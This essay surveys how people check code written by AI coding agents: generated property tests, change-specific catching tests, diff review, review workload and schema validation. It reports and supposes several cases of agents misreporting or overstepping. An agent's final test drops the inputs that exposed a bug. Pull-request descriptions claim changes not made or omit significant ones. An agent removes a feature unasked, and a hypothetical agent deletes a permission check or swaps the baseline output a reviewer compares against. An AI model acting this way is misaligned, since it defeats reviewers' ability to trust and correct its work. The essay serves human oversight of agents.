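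Two programs that share an assumption can still disagree when an input breaks it. Claessen and Hughes compared two programs they had written to find contradictions in sets of logical statements. Both programs assumed that no statement contained the same term twice. Comparing them on random inputs exposed three bugs, which Claessen and Hughes attributed to unjustified assumptions about the input. The programs used very different methods, so a bad input probably affected them differently. The launch interceptor programs that used the wrong circle went wrong in the same way, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the error.

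### Properties written by models

If models can find good properties by themselves, a team gets many more tests for little effort. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools that attempt this on ten widely used programs, two each from databases, compilers, system software, deep learning libraries and engines that serve language models. Proptest-AI gives a model the documentation for one feature and asks for tests. Agentic-PBT directs a coding agent to read the code and documentation, write tests, run them and revise any test whose failure looks like a false alarm.

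The researchers first ran both tools on 30 features of each program, with Claude Opus 5 and with the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash. They then chose Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 to look for bugs in 742 features. The agent had no access to the web or to the project's history, so it could not look up known bugs. The researchers ran the finished tests for an hour per feature. A model discarded the failures it classified as false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced the rest before reporting any to the programs' developers.

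| Developers' response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, new | 65 |
| Confirmed, but someone else had already reported it | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| No decision yet | 68 |
| Total | 180 |

After all the screening, 109 of the 112 reports with a decision (97%) described real bugs. In a random sample of 30 unscreened failures from the first stage, only 9 were real for Agentic-PBT and 4 for Proptest-AI. A team that sent every failure straight back to its coding agent would therefore be asking it to change a lot of correct code. The researchers did not check the failures that the model discarded, so nobody knows how many real bugs were among them.

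In 156 of the 180 bug reports, the program returned a wrong result rather than crashing. For example, the database ArangoDB has a function that replaces one piece of text with another. The agent's test generated random strings and compared the function's output with that of Python's replacement function. The outputs differed when the original text was empty, because ArangoDB returned a null value and a warning instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the day after confirming the bug.

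Naziri and colleagues also sampled 500 tests to see where their properties came from. The source was documentation for 78% of the tests and code for 14%, but code's share was 38% for the engines that serve language models. About 41% of the tests compared the output with a second run or another implementation, so many of the agent's property-based tests were also metamorphic or differential. These figures are approximate because a model assigned the labels, and a second model agreed with it about the source of the property in only 75% of the cases it checked.

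The high share from documentation is encouraging for established programs, whose manuals describe what users can expect, but it is less informative about an agent's own new code. In 41% of the tests, the documentation was a description inside the code or text that the program printed, and a coding agent often writes both along with the code. If the agent describes its revenue function as "groups revenue by UTC month", a second agent can take a property to test from that description and accept fault B as correct. Agentic-PBT's instructions increase this risk because they tell the agent to test only what the code is explicitly described as doing, in order to avoid false alarms from invented requirements.

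An agent can also find a fault and then write a final test that misses it. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges data, Agentic-PBT reported a failure for calls with no dimensions to rearrange. The final version of its test no longer generated such calls, so it could not detect the failure. Someone who looked only at the final tests would have missed the bug, although it was in the agent's written report. Naziri and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the inputs an agent excludes.

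### Tests written to fail on one change

Generated tests usually have to pass on the current code. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this rule the "Regression Only Trap" in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. They proposed generating tests for each change as it arrives, to find one that fails. The generator would have about eight hours, which they consider a realistic target for the time to a first human review. They call any test that fails on the new code a weak catch, and one that fails correctly a strong catch. The hard part is telling which weak catches are strong.

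Meta, where Harman and O'Hearn work, has since tried this on backend systems with hundreds of millions of lines of code. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that pass on the code before a change (the parent version) and fail on the code after it. Each such test is a candidate catch. The method works like differential testing, with a model choosing inputs that make the two versions behave differently.

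Becker and colleagues used two methods to find candidates. The simpler one treats the change as a fault and asks a model for a test that distinguishes it from the parent version. The other asks a model to infer the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary, and to list what could go wrong. The model then puts each of those mistakes into a copy of the parent and writes a test that passes on the parent and fails on the faulty copy. The system runs these tests on the real change and keeps any that fail. For comparison, they also ran two existing test generators that were given only the parent version.

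| Method | Changes with generated tests | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator, parent only | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |
| Generator guided by planted faults, parent only | 322 | 5 (1.6%) |
| Treat the change as a fault | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
| Infer the purpose and risks of the change | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |

Across the study, 22,126 tests produced 231 candidate catches. Becker and colleagues report that the methods that look at the change produce about four times as many candidates per test as existing generators whose tests must either cover new lines or detect a planted fault. The advantage is only about twofold over the ordinary generator without those requirements. Inferring the purpose of the change seems to help more than simply seeing the change.

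Most candidates are false alarms, because developers change code to change what it does. Others fail because the test is too strict, for example by requiring a function to make a particular number of internal calls. Engineers examined 600 candidates by hand to identify such patterns and wrote rules to detect them. Three language models also scored each candidate on how likely it was to reveal a real fault. Discarding the lowest-scoring candidates cut the human review load by about 70%.

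The models were right about more than 98% of the candidates they marked as false alarms, but almost all candidates were false alarms. As Becker and colleagues point out, a program that rejected every candidate would also score very well. They believe the screening discarded no real faults, but they report no measured miss rate.

For the most promising candidates, the team sent a short message to the engineers responsible for the change. It described the difference in behaviour, such as an expression that used to be true and was now false, and asked whether it was intended. The engineers didn't have to read the test, and dismissing an intended change took a few minutes at most. The team contacted 41 engineers, who confirmed 8 faults (19.5%), 4 of which would have caused serious failures in the live system. The confirmation rate for candidates in general is probably lower, because the team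 had picked the most promising ones to ask about.

Suppose the shop already had a correct revenue report and asked an agent to rewrite it. For fault A, the message might show that March revenue for a customer with two refunds on one order changed from 135 to 235. Almost anyone at the shop would see that this is wrong. For fault D, it might show that a user who asked for another customer's data used to be refused and now gets it. Meta's rules give extra weight to unexpected changes in access permissions. Whether someone catches fault B depends more on the wording. If the message shows an order from 00:30 on 1 April moving from March to April, but doesn't mention that the time is in UTC, a busy person may well approve the change.

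If the revenue report is new, the method can't catch faults A, B or C, because no test of the report can pass on an earlier version that doesn't have the report. It could still catch fault D, since the permission check existed before the change.

The method also depends on who answers the question. Harman and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, the author of a change can decide whether a test's result is acceptable, and they allow that the author may be a machine. An agent that wrote a query in UTC would probably reply that the move to April was intended, so the question has to go to someone who knows what the shop asked for.

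## Diff review: what changed, and what the display hides

In each message, Meta's engineers read a description of one difference in behaviour and were asked whether they had intended it. A code diff shows a reviewer every changed line at once, and the reviewer has to work out which ones matter. The diff can expose a fault that no test exercises, such as the deleted permission check in fault D, but only if the reviewer notices it among the other changes.

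### How a program works out a line diff

A diff program normally has only the two versions of a file, with no record of what the author did in between. Many edit scripts, or lists of line deletions and insertions, would turn the old version into the new one. One of them deletes everything and inserts the whole new file, so the program looks for the shortest script. Eugene Myers published a fast way to find it in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (1986), and the version control system Git still uses his method by default.

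Suppose a function in the shop's software has five lines, and an agent moves the first line to just before the last.

```diff
-require_access(user, customer)
 orders = load_orders(customer)
 refunds = load_refunds(orders)
 report = net_by_month(orders, refunds)
+require_access(user, customer)
 return report
```

Let the old version have *N* lines and the new one *M*, and let *L* be the length of the longest sequence of lines that appears in both in the same order. The shortest script then has

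*D* = *N* + *M* − 2*L*

edits, which here is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. Keeping the permission line in place and moving the three lines below it would take six edits.

Myers's method tries zero edits, then one, then two, and so on. The pair (*x*, *y*) means that the program has processed the first *x* old lines and the first *y* new ones. A deletion adds 1 to *x*, an insertion adds 1 to *y*, and a pair of identical lines adds 1 to both without counting as an edit. In the example, the first lines differ, so the program can't leave (0, 0) without an edit. Deleting the permission line takes it to (1, 0), and the next three lines match, so it reaches (4, 3) with one edit. Inserting the permission line takes it to (4, 4), and the matching last line takes it to (5, 5), the end of both files.

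The script has no operation for moving a line, so a move appears as a deletion and an insertion. In this example, a reviewer can easily see that the two lines are the same. If an agent moves a 60-line block elsewhere in the file and changes one word in it, the reviewer may see 60 deleted lines and 60 inserted ones, with nothing marking the changed word.

Reformatting has a similar effect because the program compares the exact text of each line. If a block is indented by four spaces, the diff shows every line in it as deleted and reinserted. Most tools can hide changes in spacing, but in Python the indentation determines which lines a condition controls. An agent could indent `require_access` so that it runs only for some users, and a reviewer who had hidden spacing changes would not see the edit.

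A correct diff can still be hard to read. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (2024) shows two correct diffs of the same edit, which removed two methods and added comments to the others. One diff is much easier to understand than the other.

### Matching parts of a program

A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts. A function contains statements, a statement may contain a call, and the call contains names. In *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (2014), Falleri, Morandat and colleagues described GumTree, a tool that compares two such trees. Spacing isn't in the tree unless it changes the program's structure, so most reformatting doesn't show up in the comparison.

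GumTree first pairs identical subtrees, starting with the largest. It then works upwards and pairs larger parts, such as functions, if they are of the same type and enough of their contents already match. If the two parts contain *a* and *b* nodes, and *c* nodes in one have partners in the other, the score is

2*c* / (*a* + *b*),

and in the original version it must be above 0.5. For example, if a function grows from 20 nodes to 24 and 16 of them have partners, the score is 32/44 = 0.73, so GumTree treats it as the same function. It then looks for further matches inside the paired parts and lists the differences as insertions, deletions, updates and moves. In the five-line example, it would report a single move.

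Finding the shortest script that allows moves takes too long on large trees, so GumTree relies on these rules of thumb, which can pair the wrong nodes. If only 8 of that function's nodes still have partners after a rewrite, the score falls to 0.36, and the tool may show one function deleted and an unrelated one added. A false match can be worse. Suppose an agent deletes a permission check from the page that shows a customer's orders and writes an identical check for the new report. GumTree may pair the two and report a move, which looks like harmless tidying even though the orders page no longer checks permissions.

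Some tools use syntax trees to separate cosmetic edits from real ones. The tool in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) strips out changes to variable names and formatting before it scores how similar two versions are, because the experts who advised on it had noticed that many of an agent's changes were only of this kind. Some name changes do affect behavior, though. Renaming `user` everywhere in a function changes nothing, but replacing it with `customer` in one call to `require_access` could let anyone in.

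### Comparing results

A diff can also compare the outputs of two versions of a program, as in differential testing. Suppose the shop had a correct revenue report and an agent rewrote it, introducing fault B. Running both versions on the same orders would give this difference.

| Customer | Month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | March | 135 | 85 |
| 7 | April | no row | 50 |

The comparison has to match rows by customer and month. If it matched them by position, a change in sorting would make every row look different. It should also list rows that exist in only one version, or it would miss the new April row.

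Page screenshots can be diffed too, using a program that compares two images pixel by pixel and highlights what differs. Small differences in how computers draw text cause false alarms, so teams usually allow some tolerance, which may be large enough to hide a missing minus sign.

Generated files can show how much a small edit changes. For example, a project's lock file records the exact version of every package the project installs. An agent may add one library to the project's list, and the lock file will show that thirty other packages came with it. Code-hosting sites often collapse such files because they are long, so a reviewer may have to open them to see the changes.

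A reviewer can preview the likely result of an infrastructure change. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and databases from a written description, compares the description with what already exists and prints a plan of what it will create, change or destroy. If an agent renames a database in the description, the code diff may show one changed word, while the plan shows that Terraform will destroy the database and create an empty one. The plan is only a forecast, and it can't show values that are determined only when Terraform makes the changes.

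A reviewer relies less on the agent's account of its work when reading a diff of results than when reading a diff of code. To judge code, the reviewer has to predict what it will do, usually with the help of names, comments and a summary that the agent wrote. A reviewer who accepts the agent's assumption of one refund per order will predict that the query in fault A returns 135, but when run it actually returns 235.

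The agent can still influence which results the reviewer sees. If it chooses a test database in which no order has two refunds, the two versions will produce the same output. It may also be able to replace the stored "before" output with its own new output. So someone else should choose the data and control the earlier version.

Video also shows a reviewer only part of what a change does. In *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, Meiklejohn describes coding agents that start an application, use the new feature and attach a recording for the reviewer. He finds 30 seconds of video more informative than a long test, but warns that it proves only that the recorded feature worked at that moment. In his own app, 24% of all changes were fixes, and these often broke something nearby.

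### Fault D in the diff

Here is the diff of the shared file from which the agent deleted the permission check.

```diff
 def customer_data(user, customer):
-    if not may_view(user, customer):
-        raise AccessDenied()
     return load_customer(customer)
```

The revenue tests run as a user who is allowed to see the customer's data, so they get 135 with or without the deleted lines. The diff shows the deletion even though nobody wrote a test for it. A reviewer can ask why a new report required this change without knowing the shop's rules about refunds or time zones. Which file changed is also a clue, because the request had nothing to do with permissions.

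A trial of Rasoi, a tool that draws a map of a program's parts and marks which ones an agent has added, changed or removed, revealed a similar deletion. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers use the tool on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The map's summary listed one removed part, which turned out to be a short sound that warned users. The developer had not asked the agent to remove it. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether an ordinary line diff would have worked as well.

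Reviewers can also overlook a fault that is plainly on the screen. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 participants to review a change to five files, without telling them that two contained planted defects. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half the reviewers would find a defect in the first file, for example, about 26% would find it in the last. The position of the other defect, a missing `break` statement, made no difference.

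Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so a deletion in `permissions.py` would come after all the changes in `orders.py`. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files shown later received fewer comments. A team could put changes to access rules first with very little effort.

Before coding agents, reviewers caught some security defects by reading changes and missed others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) collected 516 Chromium OS code reviews in which people had caught a security defect, and 239 defects that had escaped review. These numbers don't give a catch rate because the researchers found the two groups in different ways.

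### Faults that a diff does not reveal

The query in fault A is new, so the diff shows all its lines as additions. Each line looks reasonable, but the diff doesn't show that an order can have several refunds.

A change that the agent should have made but didn't is even harder to notice. If the shop's data export also needed the new revenue rules but the agent never touched it, the export won't appear in the diff. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of model reviewers, treats missing work as a separate problem from false claims about the work that is there.

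Two developers in the Rasoi trial did notice missing changes, because they knew what to expect. One had asked the agent to split a large web page into new modules. The map showed no new parts, so the developer was suspicious even before running the code, which turned out to be broken. The other found that the agent had not updated the scripts that load and evaluate a model. A reviewer can prepare by listing the expected changes before opening the diff or reading the agent's summary.

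Code can also look right and still fail. Meiklejohn's concert app has announcements that tell friends which shows a user will attend. The agent's code compiled, passed the tests, and looked right to Meiklejohn when he read the diff, but a few days later he noticed that the announcements weren't appearing.

The app saved each user's attendance correctly. But some shows had no media identifier, and for those the code sent empty text to a database column that accepts only identifiers in a fixed format. The database rejected it, and the program silently discarded the error. To predict this from the diff, a reviewer would have needed to know that some shows lacked an identifier, how the column treats empty text, and what happens to the error. Comparing the announcements table before and after a user pressed the button for one of these shows would have shown that no row was added.

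### How people review agents' changes

A reviewer can find these faults only by spending time on the change, and agents produce a lot of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

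| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviews, because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the shares in the table have the same baseline as that growth, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11), and the number with a human-written comment rose by about two thirds.

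After the goal was announced, changes that the company labelled as AI-authored had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for others. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. In contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code.

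Although review was thinner, the company merged changes and undid earlier ones at about the same rates as before. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But lenient reviewers merge bad code as readily as good code, and people undo a change only after they notice it is wrong. Fault A could go unnoticed for months, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such defects.

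Review is patchy in open-source projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories, though a maintainer may read a change without recording a review. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. In repositories for AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific users of agents more than a general tendency to trust agents.

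Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how many faults reviewers find. According to earlier work cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. Its literature review also reports that comments on agents' changes are most often about whether the code works correctly, so reviewers look beyond style. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and did not find a higher risk for agents' contributions. This method counts only bugs that someone has found and fixed.

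### Summaries and displays

Agents usually write a description of each pull request, and reviewers may rely on it to decide where to look. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 23,247 agent pull requests. An automatic score flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. This figure is rough, because in a sample labelled by people the score missed 45% of the mismatches and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

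The researchers then classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which a reviewer can catch by looking for them in the diff. In 22%, the description left out significant changes. A summary of fault D that said only "adds a monthly revenue report" would belong to this second group, and a reviewer who trusted it would have no reason to open the permissions file.

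Maintainers accepted 28% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80% of the rest. More than half of the mismatched ones came from GitHub Copilot, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and "work in progress" markers, which suggests that some were unfinished. The lower acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that maintainers were good at spotting misleading summaries.

No controlled experiment appears to have measured whether changing the diff display or showing the agent's own summary affects how many defects people find in agent-written code.

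*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) randomly assigned 16 developers to work with an agent either through chat alone or with an added graph of the program that highlighted changes. On a 16-point test of how well they understood the features they had built, the median was 6.0 with the graph and 5.5 without. With eight people per group, the study could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The graph group earned more of its points on how parts of the program connected, and the chat-only group earned more of its points on where the code was.

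Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as written by a language model. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for complex sections, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough reading. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against.

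In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a language model's review. Those who had one tended to focus on the places it mentioned instead of searching elsewhere. An agent's summary might narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with an agent and found that they preferred diffs to explanations, but for 23% of prompts they watched the agent work and then checked neither. A person who approves a diff after reading the agent's summary and a model's explanation may share the agent's misunderstanding, even though the approval counts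 as human review.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop reviewing most code changes. Code review is meant to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing. He claims that agents can now do all four more cheaply. He expects people to end up approving agents' code without properly checking it, because it looks plausible and there is too much of it. Since developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, he concludes that the cost now exceeds the benefit. He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires someone to be accountable.

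Data from the company that He and colleagues studied support much of his point about volume. Silent approvals by the median reviewer roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Approving fault D without reading the deleted lines provides no check on the code.

Monperrus's case on finding defects is weaker. He cites earlier research in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements, and often missed deep logical bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite a similar result, that about 15% of the changes made after review concern how the software works. But these findings describe what reviews produce, not what share of the faults they catch. If a review leads to 100 changes and 15 fix real faults, it may have caught most of the faults in the code or very few. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the faults in agents' changes human reviewers miss,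 so there is no figure to compare with that of model reviewers.

Current evidence doesn't support replacing human reviewers outright with models. Even at high effort, the Claude reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted about half of the wrong changes to Django. In Song's experiment, the number of errors found varied widely between runs of the same review, although Monperrus describes agent reviews as deterministic.

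Monperrus concedes that when one family of models both writes and reviews code, the blind spots may be correlated, so that the reviewer misses the kind of vulnerability the writer tends to create. He proposes specialised reviewers for security. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes several agents, possibly based on different models, which must all agree before a change goes in. Requiring agreement helps only when at least one agent objects, and in Zietsman's test no agent objected to the diagnosis codes. In their own experiment, Monperrus, Ron and Baudry found that programs by different agents failed together far more often than chance would predict.

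His conclusion also makes a large exception. He would keep people involved where a change's correctness "depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". Faults A and B are of this kind, though a human reviewer helps only if they know the shop's rules or ask about them. Fault D takes less inside knowledge to spot. A model may well flag a deleted permission check as readily as a person would, and it will read the last file in the diff, which a busy person may skip.

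## Schema validation: what form can and cannot prove

Fault C is easy to miss in a diff, where it may appear only as a call to `str` around the total. A schema validator can find it from the report's output alone.

### A validator at work on the revenue report

JSON Schema is the usual language for writing schemas for JSON data. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) sets out its rules for checking values, and that edition is still widely used. *JSON Schema* (IETF, 2026), a draft from the internet standards body, says it is not ready to replace existing versions. This schema describes one row of the revenue report.

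```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["customer", "month", "currency", "net"],
  "properties": {
    "customer": { "type": "integer" },
    "month":    { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}$" },
    "currency": { "enum": ["USD"] },
    "net":      { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Under fault C, the report produces this row.

```json
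{ "customer": 7, "month": "2026-03", "currency": "USD", "net": "135" }
```

The row has all four required fields and no others. The customer number is an integer, the month fits the pattern of four digits, a hyphen and two digits, and the currency is USD, the only one allowed. But `net` contains text where the schema requires a number, so the validator rejects the row.

Only the `type` rule catches this. The `minimum` rule applies only to numbers, so a schema with a minimum but no type would accept `"135"`. Other rules are also weaker than they look. `required` checks only that a field is present, so by itself it accepts an empty value. A pattern can match any part of the text, so without the `^` and `$` that mark the start and end, `"2026-03-31"` would pass as a month. A schema can label a field with a `format` such as `date`, but validators leave that check off by default, so "next Tuesday"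 may pass as a date.

Faults A and B pass because the 235 from fault A and the 85 and 50 from fault B are all valid numbers. Fault D doesn't change the report. The shop could add a `time_zone` field whose only allowed value is `"America/New_York"`, but an agent could add that label to every row and still group the orders by UTC month.

### Rules that compare two values

Suppose each row also had a `gross` field for the value of the orders. A rule that net revenue can't exceed gross would then catch fault A, but standard JSON Schema can't express it. Wright and colleagues require the value of `maximum` to be a number written in the schema, so it can't refer to another field. Validators also evaluate each part of the data independently, so they don't need to store values from elsewhere in the document. Some validators support comparisons between fields as an extension. A standard schema can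 link two fields only by listing every allowed combination, which isn't feasible for amounts of money.

A database can state the rule in one line.

```sql
ALTER TABLE monthly_revenue ADD CHECK (net <= gross);
```

With a gross figure of 150 from the order book, the database refuses to store 235. (It would accept a row with either figure missing, so both columns also need a `NOT NULL` rule.) But if the agent calculates gross revenue from the same joined rows, order 1 counts twice there too. Gross is then 250, and 235 passes. Ordinary code can take the gross figure from a separate source:

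```python
for row in report:
    assert row["net"] <= gross_from_order_book(row["customer"], row["month"])
```

This is the same rule as in the property-based test, applied to live output instead of generated orders.

AGNTCY is an open-source project with a standard format for records that describe AI agents. *Validation Comparison*, part of its documentation, compares the project's own validator with a JSON Schema validator on 36 kinds of problem.

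| AGNTCY's own validator | JSON Schema validator | Kinds of problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Rejects | 19 | A name is a number instead of text |
| Error | Accepts | 6 | A record uses version 1.0.0 of the format, but the server uses 0.8.0 |
| Warning | Accepts | 9 | A record uses a deprecated skill |
| Warning | Rejects | 2 | An identifier doesn't fit the required pattern |

To catch the six errors that JSON Schema misses, the validator would need a fact from outside the record, such as the server's version, or would have to compare two lists inside it. The table doesn't show how often each problem occurs in practice, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from it.

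### Three uses of a schema

Agents write some data directly, such as configuration files and the arguments of tool calls. A validator can stop a malformed call before it runs, but a call that deletes March's orders can be as well formed as one that lists them.

Other data, such as the revenue report, comes from running the agent's code. The validator then checks only the rows produced in that run. Suppose the agent had left out `COALESCE`, which replaces a missing refund total with zero. Customers without refunds would get an empty value for net revenue, and the validator would reject it. But if every test customer had a refund, the fault would appear only in the live system, so the validator needs to run there too.

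An agent may also change the structure of a database. If it assumed one refund per order, it might add that assumption as a rule:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds ADD UNIQUE (order_id);
```

This command succeeds on a test database in which no order has two refunds. On a copy of the shop's real data, it fails because order 1 already has two refunds, which exposes the misunderstanding behind fault A before anyone runs the report. On a new shop's database with no refunds yet, the command would succeed, and staff would later find that they couldn't record a second refund for the same order.

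### Constrained decoding

When an agent emits data itself, software can enforce the schema while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding blocks any token after which no valid output is possible. Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *m*(*t*) be 1 if a valid output can still follow and 0 if not. The decoder then chooses the next token with probability

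*p*′(*t*) = *m*(*t*)*p*(*t*) / Σ *m*(*u*)*p*(*u*),

where the sum covers every token *u*.

Suppose an agent is adding up the orders itself and has written as far as `"net":`. For simplicity, suppose also that each figure is one token. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.4 to `235` and 0.1 to `135`. The schema requires a number, so the decoder blocks the quotation mark, and the other two probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. Fault C is now impossible, but the wrong figure, `235`, is still four times as likely as the right one, `135`.

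*ChopChop* (2025) states that any output of a constrained decoder satisfies the constraints by construction. Validating that output against the same schema should therefore always succeed, so a pass gives no evidence that the values are correct.

A second validation can still expose a problem with the decoder. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six decoding systems. The best supported twice as many schemas as the worst. Some systems accepted a schema but then ran out of time or produced output that broke it. Geng and colleagues therefore calculated a compliance rate, the share of accepted schemas for which the output was valid. The commercial systems from OpenAI and Google supported fewer schema features but had very high compliance rates.

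### Valid form, wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid output contains wrong values. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a human-checked one. The passages came from Wikipedia and from text transcripts of scanned documents and recorded meetings. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score.

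| Source | GPT-5.4's output fits the schema | Values exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Scanned documents | 92.0% | 54.6% |
| Meetings | 86.9% | 18.0% |

The best model for each source got 83.0%, 67.2% and 23.7% of the values right. In one meeting, participants gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". Both answers are valid text, so no validator could identify the correct one without the transcript.

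The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong if the expected answer was "American", and also counted correct items as wrong if they were out of order. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score on meetings rose from 18% to 37%. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also suggests that strict matching can exaggerate errors, since 10 of 23 apparent errors in values disappeared once the researchers ignored differences such as capital letters and punctuation.

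Singh and colleagues also had providers enforce the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The share of outputs that fitted the schema rose by almost 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, which the researchers do not explain. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that such results depend on the model, prompt, schema, decoder and validator together, so a team can't assume turning on enforcement will help. Singh and colleagues work for a company whose own model came sixth in the ranking, but the gap between valid form and correct values appeared for all 21 models.

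*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models with five ways of writing the prompt. The choice of prompt helped less reliable models produce valid structure, but it also increased the number of errors in the values. All these experiments had models extract facts from text, which is more like filling in a tool call than writing a program.

### Type checkers as schemas for code

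A type checker does for code what a schema validator does for data. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, a developer can declare that a function returns a number. The compiler will then reject the function if it returns text.

Fault C can still get past a type checker. One widely used JavaScript library for the PostgreSQL database returns exact decimal totals as text. If the agent declares that the query returns numbers, the compiler accepts the code without checking the declaration against the database, and the report returns `"135"` when it runs. A schema validator checks the actual output and rejects it. Separate types for UTC months and New York months could help with fault B, because the compiler would reject code that mixed them up, but only a developer who had already thought of the difference would define them.

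Constrained decoding can also enforce types. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that rejects a token if no correctly typed TypeScript program can follow from it. For example, suppose a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. The system rejects a continuation that passes `num` unchanged but accepts `.toString()`, which converts it to text.

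On average, 94% of the compilation errors in the experiments were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The system cut compilation errors by 75% on one set of short programming tasks and by 52% on another. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% when models wrote new programs. One model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote 26 programs that compiled only with the system's help, and 9 of them still gave wrong results.

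In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on the same six models and found that the models passed more tests without the constraints in all 24 combinations of model, task set and randomness setting. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, solved 82% of one set of tasks without constraints and 72% with them.

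The system doesn't support all of TypeScript, so it raises false alarms. Its type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that one model wrote without constraints. When an ordinary check rejects a correct program, someone can investigate, but a false alarm during decoding makes the model write different code. In one case, a model began to call a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows a function to be defined after the code that calls it, but the system does not. The model instead wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number, and the resulting program had correct types but did the wrong thing.

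The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mündler and colleagues applied the constraints only when a model's first program failed to compile, so the constraints couldn't break a program that already worked, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied them to every program. When Biagiola's team switched to a simpler configuration language, whose rules the decoder could cover completely, constraints improved results by amounts ranging from 2.5% for a large model to 54% for a small one.

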